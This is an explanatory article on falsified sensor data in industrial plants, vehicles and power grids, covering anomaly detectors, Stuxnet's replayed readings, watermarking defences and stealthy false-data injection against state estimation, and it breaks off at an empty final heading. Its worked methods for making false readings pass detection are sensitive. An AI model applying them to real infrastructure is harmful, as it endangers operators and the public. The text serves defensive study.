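# Falsified Telemetry and AI-Based Intrusion Detection in Industrial Systems and Vehicles

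## How plant and vehicle data reach a detector, and where they can be falsified

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. It runs waterworks, power grids, pipelines and railways, and every modern car has a small version of it. Much of the equipment is decades old and hard to replace, so operators who want to catch intruders tend to add a detector to their existing network. Many of these detectors use machine learning. Engineers train a model on records of normal operation, and the detector raises an alarm when new data differ too much from the patterns in those records.

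The detector works from telemetry, the measurements and status reports that equipment sends to the systems supervising it, and has no direct access to the physical process. An attacker who can change the telemetry can therefore make a plant in trouble look normal. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, includes this among possible incidents. It describes inaccurate information sent to operators either to disguise unauthorized changes or to provoke the operators into harmful actions. How well the disguise works depends on where the attacker changes the data and what else the detector can compare them with.

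### The path of one reading

In a water storage tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the level with its set points, starting the pump at a low mark and stopping it at a high one. The pump changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. This control loop can keep running without a human or a central computer.

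The PLC also reports the level and the pump's state to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system over cable, fiber, radio or a telephone line. The SCADA system collects data from many controllers and lets operators supervise them. Its server stores each reading in an archive, called the data historian, and sends it to the human-machine interface (HMI), the screen where an operator reads values and gives commands. The detector usually gets its copy from the SCADA system too. In the example plant in *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020), the detector analyzes only what the SCADA server has received from the PLC. The archive is also the natural source of the "normal" records on which engineers train the model.

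A level reading passes through sensor wiring, a PLC, a network and a server before any detector evaluates it. Anyone who controls one of these can alter the reading.

A vehicle has the same parts in a smaller space. Small computers called control units manage the engine, brakes and steering, and broadcast their readings on a shared line called the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. The brake control unit receives a wheel's speed from its sensor and broadcasts it on the bus to the dashboard, the other control units and any connected detector. Trucks and delivery vans often also have a transmitter that sends position and engine data to a fleet operator's server. Unlike in the waterworks, control and supervision share the same line, so a single false message on the bus can mislead both the control units and the detector that monitors them.

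### Before the controller or after it

Suppose an attacker changes the level reading between the sensor and the PLC, so that a nearly full tank reads as half full. The PLC keeps the pump running and the tank overflows. The PLC works correctly, but its input is false, and the detector receives the same false reading. An attacker can also falsify readings without being on the network. *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) lists experiments in which researchers disturbed motion sensors with sound and spoofed laser rangefinders from outside.

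If an attacker changes the reading between the PLC and the SCADA server, the PLC still has the true level and runs the tank properly. The false reading alone affects only the data that supervisors and detectors receive. It becomes dangerous when the attacker also interferes with the pump directly and uses the false reading to hide the result. This is called a concealment attack. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while operators' screens showed normal speeds.

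The difference is easy to write down. Erba and Tippenhauer describe a plant, as control engineers do, with two equations:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + D·u(k)

Here x is the true state of the plant at time step k (the level), u is the controller's command (pump on or off), y is what the sensors report, and A, B, C and D are constants that describe the plant. If the attacker replaces y with a false y′ before it reaches the controller, the controller computes a wrong u from y′, which enters the first equation and makes the real level x wrong. If the attacker replaces y after the controller has read it, u still comes from the true y, and only the detector works from y′.

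This also affects what could give the attacker away. A falsified input to the controller has physical consequences, and other instruments may register them: the inlet flow meter keeps turning although the tank is supposedly only half full. After the controller, the true reading still exists in the PLC and on any gauge bolted to the tank, so a technician who walks over and looks can find the discrepancy. (If the attacker has taken over the PLC itself, as in Stuxnet, only the gauge is left.)

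### Why the messages carry no proof of origin

Falsifying readings would be harder if each one carried a cryptographic signature showing which device sent it and that nobody had altered it since. Many industrial protocols have no such protection, and Erba gives two reasons. First, the equipment is expensive and long-lived, and its designers assumed a network with no outside connection. Second, many of the devices are small microcontrollers with real-time deadlines, which the extra computation might make them miss. Erba's dissertation also lists the CAN bus as unprotected.

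The age of the protocols only partly explains why operators still go without secure versions. These "have been available for over two decades", according to February 2026 guidance on the problem from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by MeriTalk. CISA had interviewed operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, they said that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component itself did. They worried about delay, because one standard for electrical substations allows certain protection messages 3 milliseconds end to end. They also feared that an expired certificate might cause a device to discard a critical safety message. Many preferred to divide up their networks and monitor them continuously, which they found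 more predictable and easier to justify.

Operators install monitoring partly because the readings are unauthenticated, but a monitor that relies on those same readings is also vulnerable to falsified data.

### Watching the traffic or watching the water

Some detectors monitor network traffic, tracking which devices communicate with each other, how often, and with what kinds of message. Others, called process-data detectors, check sensor readings and actuator states. *Poster* (2026), a short paper on matching industrial detectors to threats, gives the standard example of how the two differ. A detector that models packet timing should do well against an attacker who floods the network with messages, while a detector that models the process may miss the flood. The reverse holds for falsified telemetry, because a false water level in a well-formed message that arrives on schedule leaves no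 timing anomaly to detect.

Timing detectors also have trouble with harmless network changes. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, simulated an industrial control system and replaced its cables with a wireless link, without changing the process. On one connection the average gap between messages barely changed, from 46.06 to 45.97 milliseconds, but when the radio channel was poor the standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. A detector trained on the cabled network cannot distinguish this added variation from an attack.

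A plant can run separate detectors for traffic and process data, but Lenz and colleagues point out that each then needs its own training data and tuning, and that there is no settled way to combine their alerts. They have been looking for a single model to cover both, and in one attempt they used a large language model on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed widely used by researchers. Monitoring the whole process needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. When they monitored parts of the plant separately, the model raised alerts almost constantly in all but one of them.

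### Residuals, thresholds and seven false alarms a day

A process-data detector predicts what a sensor should report and compares that with what it does report. The difference, reported value minus expected value, is called the residual. For the tank, an engineer could write the prediction by hand. If the tank has a floor area of 50 square meters and inflow exceeds outflow by one cubic meter a minute, the level should rise 2 centimeters in a minute, from 3.00 meters to 3.02. If the sensor then reports 3.03, the residual is 1 centimeter. If an attacker opens a drain that lets out two extra cubic meters a minute, the level falls to 2.98 and the residual is minus 4 centimeters, which is easy to spot. But if the attacker also changes the reported level to 3.02, the residual is zero.

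Erba and Tippenhauer call detectors model-based if they use hand-written physics and model-free if they learn the plant's behavior from data. Model-free detectors take less engineering work and are easier to move between plants. They include autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to reproduce normal readings. An autoencoder's residual is called the reconstruction error and is usually averaged over all the sensors, so in a plant with fifty sensors, a large error on one sensor adds only a fiftieth of its size to the result.

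Whatever the model, its residuals are never quite zero in normal operation, because sensors are noisy and pumps start a little late. Somebody has to choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. A common way is to run the detector on attack-free data and take a high percentile of the errors. The 99.5th percentile sounds strict, since 99.5% of normal errors lie below it. But a detector that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day, and

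1,440 × 0.005 = 7.2

so the error crosses the threshold about seven times a day with no attack at all. Fifty sensors with a separate threshold each would produce about 360 crossings.

A control room will not keep investigating seven false alarms a day for long. *DAICS* (2020), which presents a neural-network detector for industrial plants, says that too sensitive a setting gives the technician too many alerts to verify, too conservative a setting misses real attacks, and either can make the system useless. Raising the threshold to the 99.95th percentile would reduce the tank detector's false alarms to about five a week, but the detector would then ignore every deviation smaller than the new limit.

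Operators can also require the error to persist. If errors in successive minutes were independent, requiring two crossings in a row would reduce the expected number of false alarms to 1,440 × 0.005² a day, or about one in four weeks. The real gain is smaller because successive errors are related. A sticking valve, for example, disturbs the readings for many minutes. The usual method is an averaging window, in which the detector compares the threshold with the mean error over a period such as the last ten minutes, instead of the latest error alone. This filters out most isolated spikes, but it also hides most short attacks, since one bad minute in ten counts for only a tenth, and it delays the alarm for longer attacks.

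Recall is the share of attack time steps that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal time steps that it flags, 0.5% in the example. Neither measures how likely a given alarm is to be real, because that also depends on how rare attacks are. If there is one hour-long attack a year, a detector with a recall of 0.9 flags 54 minutes of it. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 2,600 normal minutes that year, so roughly 98% of the minutes it flags are false alarms.

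Plain accuracy, the share of all time steps that the detector classifies correctly, is misleading here because normal operation dominates the data, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores well. When Lenz and colleagues compared ways of sorting sensor values into bins for their detector, one method reached an accuracy of 0.77 with a recall of 0.00.

A poor recall figure does not show why a detector missed attacks. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) separates three possibilities: the model of normal behavior may be out of date, the residuals under attack may look too much like ordinary residuals, or the residuals may be informative but the threshold badly placed. In its case study of one detector, a model that predicted normal behavior better did not necessarily separate attacks from normal behavior better. The same change to the model either lowered average precision (a measure of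 how consistently attack steps rank above normal ones, with 1 as perfect) from 0.573 to 0.452 or raised it to 0.593, depending on which data served as the normal reference. This is a reason for caution about any single headline score, including some of those in later sections.

Tuning is harder in a working plant than on a benchmark. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes learned detectors as well suited to OT because devices there behave regularly, but reports that false alarms remain a problem where the process often changes for legitimate reasons. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) found in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* that training a detector on examples of attacks, rather than on normal data alone, takes a large number of examples, which few operators could record and label in a plant that has to keep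 running. They suggest that the need for training data and tuning may be one reason industrial detectors are so little used.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can reach

Whether an attacker can fool the detector depends on what the attacker knows about the plant and about the detector. Knowledge of the plant means knowing its physics, or at least having a stock of recorded readings. Erba tests attackers with several levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows how the detector works and can compute false readings to evade it. A black-box attacker doesn't, but can train their own model on data from the plant and use it to generate plausible readings. The least informed attacker knows neither the physics nor the detector and sends simple false readings.

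It is sensible to test a detector against attackers with white-box access, even if that seems a strong assumption. An intruder who has been in the network long enough to rewrite telemetry may well have been able to read the archive, and perhaps the detector's files.

An attacker's reach, the set of readings they can change, depends on their position on the data path. An attacker who controls the SCADA server can rewrite every value in the plant. One who controls a single substation or pumping station can rewrite the values that pass through it and make them agree with each other, but neighboring stations still report what they measure. An attacker who controls a single sensor can change only that sensor's reading.

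Which readings an attacker can falsify matters because readings in a plant depend on each other. When a pump runs, the flow rises, the pressure changes and the level follows. Erba and Tippenhauer call this spatial consistency. They compare an attacker who breaks it to one who replays old footage from a camera in a public square, which anyone who can check the weather from another window will notice. They also describe temporal consistency, which requires the false signal to match the true one when it starts and when it stops, or the level will appear to jump.

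Replay, which means sending previously recorded normal readings in place of current ones, is a very strong attack when the attacker controls every sensor. But when Erba's dissertation limited the attacker to fewer than 95% of the readings, replay performed badly against neural-network detectors and increased the number of alarms, because the replayed values no longer fitted the genuine ones. This result is encouraging for defenders, but it applies to plain replay, and Erba went on to build attacks that take the correlations between readings into account.

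### How often this matters, and who has such a detector

Security incidents in operational technology (OT) are common, but estimates vary. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that 22% of the 330 respondents to the SANS Institute's annual survey of industrial practitioners had an incident in the past twelve months. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the 2026 share at 34%, the largest single-year rise SANS has recorded. In a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders by the security vendor Claroty, 58% reported attacks that affected operations (*New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators*, October 2026). The gap between the two surveys is unsurprising because they asked different people different questions, and Claroty sells protection against such attacks.

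Very few reported incidents appear to involve falsified telemetry. The most frequent incidents in the 2026 SANS survey involved stolen credentials shared between office and plant systems, or ransomware, which victims notice because it demands payment. Respondents could report only what they noticed, so the survey would miss any successful concealment attack.

Detection also got slower. The 696 respondents to the 2026 survey caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*), down from nearly half in the 2025 survey (Christopher). Dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of incidents, more than any other method, and 43% of respondents named budget as the main obstacle to having more of them. In the 2025 survey, 49% of respondents had detection made for OT, and only 26% of those called it highly effective, or about one respondent in eight. SANS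 Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) adds that visibility was poorest near the controllers and the process equipment, where a false reading would enter.

Learned detection is rarer still. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarizes a Takepoint Research survey, co-sponsored by two security vendors, in which 33.8% of respondents reported using AI for threat detection and 31.5% for network monitoring and anomaly detection. Only 7.9% had deployed AI for more than one OT security function. The detection and monitoring categories mix traffic and process data, so the share of plants that use a trained model to check process readings such as water level is unknown and probably much smaller. Just over a third of respondents had any controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation or adversarial inputs, and 7.6% were very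 confident in those controls because they had tested them.

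## Stuxnet: recorded readings replayed to operators, and watermarking as a test for replay

The enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran, separated uranium isotopes in thousands of gas centrifuges, which are tall, fast-spinning rotors. The centrifuges were an old design that often broke down, and Iran built replacements faster than they failed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that this worked only because the plant had a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the system shut valves to isolate it, and the others kept running. Isolating several centrifuges in the same group raised the gas pressure in the rest, so each group also had an exhaust valve that opened when the group's pressure sensor read too high.

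Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, infected the PLCs at this plant or one very like it. Its goal was to reprogram the PLCs and hide the changes from the operators, according to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the analysis by the security company Symantec. The malware contained two separate attacks, which many accounts treat as one.

### The pressure attack and the speed attack

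The earlier attack targeted the protection system. Malicious code in the PLC intercepted the sensor inputs before they reached the legitimate control program. Once the plant had been running steadily, the code recorded 21 seconds of readings, then closed valves so that gas kept entering many of the centrifuges but could not leave. While the pressure rose, it replayed the recording in a loop to the legitimate program, and from there the readings reached the control-room screens and any alarm software. The legitimate program kept issuing commands, but they no longer affected the valves.

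The exhaust valves had their own small pressure controllers, which should have reacted to the real pressure. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. If so, an intruder in a single PLC could tamper with both of the plant's checks on pressure.

The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It ran them well above normal speed for 15 minutes and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which takes a rotor through speeds at which it vibrates and may break. The malware suspended the legitimate program instead of recording and replaying readings. The suspended program stopped updating the speed values in the PLC's memory, so any screen that read them would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. Because rotor speed is constant in normal operation,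 an unchanging value would have looked normal.

According to Langner, the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that the speed attack replayed recordings. This misconception also appears in research on replay. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes the 21-second loop as cover for the speed attack.

Stuxnet replayed the same 21 seconds of readings for as long as the attack lasted. Sensor noise almost never repeats exactly, so a program that compared each stretch of readings with the one before could have detected the loop. A longer recording would evade that check, and the theory of replay detection assumes that the attacker has one.

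### The damage and the discovery

Stuxnet's code is good evidence of what it was built to do. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analyzed the earliest known version in *Stuxnet 0.5* and found that it checked for device labels and a centrifuge arrangement that match Natanz. The target was less certain before that version came to light. In November 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security called for more confirmation in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, though it accepted that Stuxnet could disrupt or destroy plants with centrifuges of this type.

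The malware's effect on the centrifuges is much less clear. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the problems at Natanz visible in international inspectors' 2009 reports could have had another cause. By his own estimate, the malware set the Iranian program back two years. McDonald and colleagues also do not know whether the pressure attack worked, but they infer from the later switch to attacking rotor speed that it did not fully satisfy its makers.

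The analysts also differ somewhat on intent. McDonald and colleagues stress that the pressure attack was written to wait for pressures several times the normal level, which could seriously damage the equipment and even turn the gas solid. Langner puts more emphasis on how closely the code monitored the centrifuges. He thinks the attackers wanted to avoid a catastrophe, which engineers would have investigated, and instead wear the rotors out so that they broke early. Centrifuges at the plant often failed, so a few more failures would not have stood out.

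As far as is publicly known, no process alarm at Natanz exposed either attack. Someone submitted the early version to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version was much easier to notice because it spread on its own, using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, discovered it by chance in 2010.

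Langner names several things that could have revealed the speed attack earlier, none of which depended on the readings that the malware had falsified. Staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The engineering software's diagnostic features could have shown that the control program had stopped running, for up to an hour at a time. And if the plant used the supervisory software that Stuxnet infected, anyone who analyzed its traffic with the PLCs would have noticed something wrong within hours.

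### Why a full replay looks normal

Replayed readings pass a detector trained on normal readings because they were recorded during normal operation. If an attacker replays every sensor, the tank detector will raise only its usual false alarms, roughly seven a day, while the tank overflows.

Communications of the ACM has reported on Iranian researchers who hope to use machine-learning anomaly detectors against a replay like Stuxnet's. Such a detector needs at least one input that the attacker has not replaced, because a better learning algorithm doesn't help if it receives only replayed values.

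One might expect more from a detector that also knows the controller's commands and predicts how the plant should respond to them. But if the controller receives the replayed readings too, it computes its commands from them, and the commands and the readings soon agree. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli worked out in 2009 when this happens, and Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the field, give the result. The detector keeps a running estimate of the plant's state and corrects it with each new reading. When the replay begins, the estimate belongs to the present and the readings to the past, so the residuals may jump. What becomes of the mismatch depends on the matrix

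𝒜 = (A + B·L)(I − K·C)

where A, B and C describe the plant as before, L turns the state estimate into a command, K is the weight the estimator gives to a new reading, and I is the identity matrix. Each time step multiplies the mismatch by 𝒜. In a plant with a single state variable and 𝒜 = 0.8, about a tenth of it is left after ten steps. From then on the residuals are practically the recorded ones, and the detection rate sinks to the false alarm rate. With 𝒜 = 1.1 the mismatch would grow until the detector caught it. So some plants are protected from replay by a side effect of how their controllers are tuned, but a defender can't count on having one of those.

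### A secret signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy was to give the plant something new to respond to. The controller adds a small random signal φ, the watermark, to each command:

u = u* + φ

Here u* is the command the controller would have sent without the watermark. The watermark averages zero, and only the controller and the detector have access to its values. Live readings contain the plant's response to the current watermark, while a recording contains its response to an old one.

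The arithmetic is simplest for a hypothetical plant without memory, in which each reading y is the sum of the watermark φ and noise e. In this example, the noise has variance 1 and the watermark has variance 0.5. The detector is given φ and subtracts it from y.

Normal operation: y − φ = e, with variance 1

Replay: y′ − φ = φ′ + e′ − φ, with variance 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2

The primes mark recorded values. The recording still contains the old watermark φ′, so subtracting the new one increases the variance instead of reducing it. Without a watermark, the variance would be 1 in both cases, and the detector could not tell them apart. The same sum holds approximately in much more complicated systems. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a robot that steers by camera, where the variance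 under replay is the normal residual variance plus the effects of the old and new watermarks.

A detector needs many readings to spot a doubled variance reliably. If the noise follows a bell curve and the threshold is set so that 0.5% of readings trigger false alarms in normal operation, replay raises the share of alarms to only 4.7%. If the detector instead averages the squares of fifty residuals and keeps the false alarm rate per window at 0.5%, it catches about 85% of the windows under replay. At one reading a minute, each window takes 50 minutes, so a plant that can be damaged in ten minutes needs more frequent readings or a stronger watermark.

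### What the watermark costs

The watermark disturbs the plant constantly, even when nobody is attacking it. In the example, it raises the variance of the plant's output in normal operation from 1 to 1.5. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) optimize the chance of detection "by conceding control performance". They checked their results in simulations.

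Liu and colleagues give the exact price for a linear plant with an optimal controller. Control engineers measure performance by a cost J, a weighted average of the squared deviations of the plant and the squared control effort. The watermark raises it by

ΔJ = tr[(V + Bᵀ·S·B)·Q]

where Q is the covariance of the watermark, V is the weight on control effort, S measures how much a disturbance of the plant's state will cost later, and tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single actuator this is just (V + B²·S) times the watermark's variance. The average rise in the detector's test statistic under replay is also proportional to Q, so doubling the evidence doubles the cost. If a plant has several actuators, the best use of a given budget is to put all of the randomness into one fixed combination of them, chosen so that the sensors respond strongly and the process suffers little.

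Watermarking can be changed in three ways to reduce the control performance it sacrifices. One, which Liu and colleagues credit to Fang and colleagues, is to switch the watermark on only periodically. Another is to let successive watermark values depend on each other, which gives the designer more freedom to choose a signal that disturbs control less but makes each value partly predictable from earlier ones. A third moves the watermark to the sensors, where each sensor transforms its output with a secret filter and the receiver undoes the transformation. This doesn't reduce control performance, and it can also help isolate a replay. However, every sensor needs equipment that can do the filtering, which old plants often lack, and the method starts to resemble message authentication, which the operators of those plants have delayed adopting.

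The formula also assumes that the plant is linear, but few real plants are. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives a way to choose the watermark for nonlinear plants, again by weighing detection against lost performance. The method adds the watermark to the existing command and leaves the controller and detector unchanged, which should matter to plant operators.

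### Sensors that report anything they like

Satchidanandan and Kumar consider a harder case than replay, in which every sensor may be malicious and the sensors may collude and report any values. In their defense, called dynamic watermarking, the actuators add private random signals to their inputs and then check whether the reported readings reflect those signals as expected.

The memoryless plant shows why this can work. The detector can check that the reading has a variance of 1.5 and that the reading minus the watermark has a variance of 1. Subtracting the watermark lowers the variance of a genuine reading by 0.5 but raises the variance of a false reading unrelated to the watermark by 0.5, so no such false reading can pass both checks.

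A malicious sensor that uses its true reading y, which contains a trace of the watermark, can pass both checks only by reporting, in effect, y itself. To pass, its report must have variance 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the watermark. The sensor's only information about the watermark is y, and the best estimate of the watermark from y is y/3. The report's covariance with the watermark therefore equals its covariance with y/3, so its covariance with y must be 1.5. Two signals that each have variance 1.5 can have a covariance of 1.5 only if they vary in exactly the same way.

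Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that in linear plants with memory, under certain conditions, any distortion that malicious sensors add without being detected has an average power of zero. This is a long-run average, so a short burst of false readings hardly changes it. They therefore also derive statistical tests that work within a bounded delay at a controlled false alarm rate. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) extends the approach to linear plants with several inputs and outputs whose sensors see only part of the state. Its proofs cover a specified class of attacks that is wider than replay.

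Two of the conditions that matter a great deal in practice are that the defender knows the plant's equations and that the attacker does not control the actuators. At Natanz, the malware ran in the PLC and controlled the actuators. During the pressure attack, the legitimate program was still running on false inputs, so a watermark test inside it might well have raised an alarm, but an attacker who could rewrite the PLC could also have read the watermark or removed the test. During the speed attack, the test would not have run at all. A useful test would have needed a watermark that reached the drives by a path outside the PLC. Engineers would also have had to be willing to add random variations to the speed of rotors that were already breaking.

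### An attacker who models the plant

Even with actuators that haven't been compromised, the watermark works only while it stays secret. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán and colleagues found that Mo's original watermark fails against an attacker who learns how the plant behaves, rather than only recording and replaying data. After watching commands and readings for long enough, such an attacker can fit a model to them, estimate the current watermark, and work out how the plant should respond to it.

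This seems to contradict Satchidanandan and Kumar, whose malicious sensors may know the plant perfectly, but those sensors do not see the private signal that goes into the actuators. An attacker who can also read the commands gets the watermark with them, and the argument about the memoryless plant no longer holds. The command path therefore has to be protected, which is difficult in a plant with unencrypted protocols. The 2026 robot study by Parameshwaran and colleagues assumes that the attacker cannot observe the watermark.

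Most of the replies try to make the plant harder for an attacker to learn. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues proposed using several watermarks, and later a detector in which local controllers share the work with the remote controller and signals go out only intermittently. Liu and colleagues report a proof that this later version detects all three of the attacker types its designers define. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) suggests varying the controller and estimator parameters over time. The two sides of the loop cancel out the variation, so the plant runs as before, but an eavesdropper sees a changing system that is hard to identify.

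Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive detectors can be ineffective against an attacker who knows the model and has access to some of the inputs and outputs. They argue that the defender therefore has little choice but to act on the plant in a way the attacker can't predict. That seems right, but each of these schemes replaces one secret with another, and an intruder who can read the memory of the machine running the scheme would defeat it.

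### Tests on a motor, an emulator and a simulated robot

Much of this work rests on proofs and simulations. An early exception among studies of attacks, *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems*, used four connected water tanks controlled over a wireless network to illustrate replay and other attacks, along with possible countermeasures.

*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025), which concerns machine tool controllers, reports a more recent hardware test of watermarking. Here "dynamic" means that the watermark's strength changes during operation, which differs from Satchidanandan and Kumar's use of the word. A program trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards, chooses the strength. It is rewarded when the detector is confident and penalized for using energy and disturbing the machine. The watermark is therefore weak in ordinary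 operation and stronger once the detector indicates a possible attack.

The team trained the program on a software model of a stepper motor, the kind found in 3D printers, and then ran it on the real motor. They replayed old position readings while driving the motor wrongly, and the detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples. This shows that the method tolerates the delays and jitter of actual hardware, but the test covered only one small motor with one position sensor, and the team compared the method with rivals only on the software model. In that comparison, a rival method that assumed one fixed linear model and tuned its watermark online produced a watermark so weak that the method raised almost no alarms.

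Aftabi and colleagues also measured the trade-off on an emulator of an industrial machine-tool controller. They trained versions of the program with some of the rewards removed.

| What the training rewarded | Time steps with an alarm after replay began | Disturbance of normal motion, relative to the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Low energy use, control performance and confident detection (full version) | 69% | 1 |
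| Low energy use only | 5% | about 0.06 |
| Confident detection only | over 99% | about 100 |

The full version is a sensible compromise, since an operator doesn't need an alarm at every step. But somebody has to choose its weights for each process, which the team lists as a limitation of the method.

The robot study, from November 2026, applies the idea to video instead of single readings. A simulated robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and the attacker replaces its camera feed with an earlier recording. A neural network predicts how a compressed version of the image should change in response to the watermarked commands. The detector caught none of 30 replays without a watermark and 29 of 30 with one, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it raised an alarm before the attack started.

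The watermark also caused false alarms. The detector flagged 6 of 30 clean runs with the watermark, compared with none without it. As with the tank detector, real attacks would be so rare that nearly every alarm would be false.

Parameshwaran and colleagues then connected the detector to a supervisor that stops the robot when evidence of an attack persists. During replay attacks without the supervisor, the robot came within 3 centimeters of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs. With the supervisor, it never came that close, although two of the 30 stops occurred before the attack had begun. To stop safely without its camera, the robot relied on measurements of its own position and speed, which the researchers assumed the attacker could not tamper with.

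## Power grids: false measurements that pass the state estimator's check

The replay at Natanz worked because every reading passed through controllers that the malware had taken over. False readings are harder to hide in a transmission grid, because hundreds of substations report to the control center separately and their readings can be checked against each other. For example, the power that one substation sends down a line should roughly match what the next one receives. Power engineers have used such checks since the 1970s to find faulty meters. In 2009, three computer scientists showed that the checks give no protection against an attacker who knows how the readings are related.

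### What operators estimate, and why

Grid operators need to know the voltage at every bus, which is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. In an alternating-current grid, each voltage has a magnitude and an angle. The angle measures how far the voltage's oscillation is ahead of or behind that of a reference bus, and power flows from buses whose angles lead to buses whose angles lag. The voltages at all the buses are called the state of the grid. Operators can use the state to calculate the flow on every line, including lines without meters, and to check whether the grid would keep working if it lost a line or a generator.

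Ordinary meters measure power and voltage magnitude but not voltage angles, and all their readings are slightly wrong. Software in the control center therefore calculates the state that best fits all the readings, which engineers call state estimation. This works because there are many more meters than unknowns. For example, a standard 300-bus model grid used for testing has 1,122 meters for 300 state variables.

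In a simplified linear model, the readings depend on the state like this:

z = H·x + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x the list of n state variables and e the meter errors. The matrix H depends on which lines connect which buses and on the electrical properties of those lines. The estimator chooses the state x̂ that makes the residuals z − H·x̂ as small as possible, giving more weight to accurate meters:

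x̂ = (Hᵀ·W·H)⁻¹·Hᵀ·W·z

W contains the reciprocal of each meter's error variance. If the only errors are ordinary noise, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's variance, follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The operator sets a threshold that this sum rarely exceeds by chance. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) separates this test, which detects that something is wrong, from the next step of identifying the suspect meter, often by its unusually large residual. The operator can then discard that reading and estimate the grid's state again.

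### Three buses, three meters

Suppose that three identical lines join three buses in a triangle, with one meter on each line. In suitable units, the flow on a line equals the difference in angle between its ends. If x2 and x3 are the amounts by which buses 2 and 3 lag behind bus 1, then

P12 = x2

P23 = x3 − x2

P13 = x3

and so P12 + P23 = P13, whatever the state. With x2 = 1.0 and x3 = 1.5, the flows are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5.

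If an attacker changes the third reading to 1.8, the relation fails, because 1.0 and 0.5 add up to 1.5. The best fit is 1.1, 0.6 and 1.7, which leaves a residual of magnitude 0.1 on each meter. If the meters have a standard error of 0.02, the test statistic is 3 × 0.1² / 0.02² = 75. The threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.5% is 7.9, so the test raises an alarm. It can't identify the false meter, though, because all three residuals are equally large.

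If the attacker also changes the second reading from 0.5 to 0.8, the readings become 1.0, 0.8 and 1.8. The relation holds again, so the residuals are zero. The operator sees bus 3 drawing 2.6 units of power when it really draws 2.0. A similar change in the other direction could make an overloaded line look safe.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in any grid that the linear model describes. Let a be the list of false amounts added to the readings. If a = H·c for some list of numbers c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

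z + H·c − H·(x̂ + c) = z − H·x̂

which is the old one. A stricter threshold doesn't help, since the false readings produce exactly the residuals that the genuine ones would have produced. In the triangle, c was (0, 0.3) and a was (0, 0.3, 0.3).

The triangle has two state variables and therefore two undetectable directions, one that shifts x2 and one that shifts x3. Every undetectable change is a combination of these. If engineers protect the meter on line 1–2 so that its reading is always genuine, the attacker can no longer shift x2 undetected. Protecting the meter on line 1–3 as well removes the remaining direction. The two genuine readings then determine the whole state, so the estimator can detect any false value on the third meter.

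Each protected meter has to be independent of the others. A second one on line 1–2 would not block any more of the attacks that pass the check. Blocking all of them in a grid with n state variables takes n independent protected meters, so the protected meters must be able to determine the state by themselves. Engineers call a grid observable when its meters can determine its state, and *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) treats observability and protection against these attacks as one problem.

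### What the attacker must know and reach

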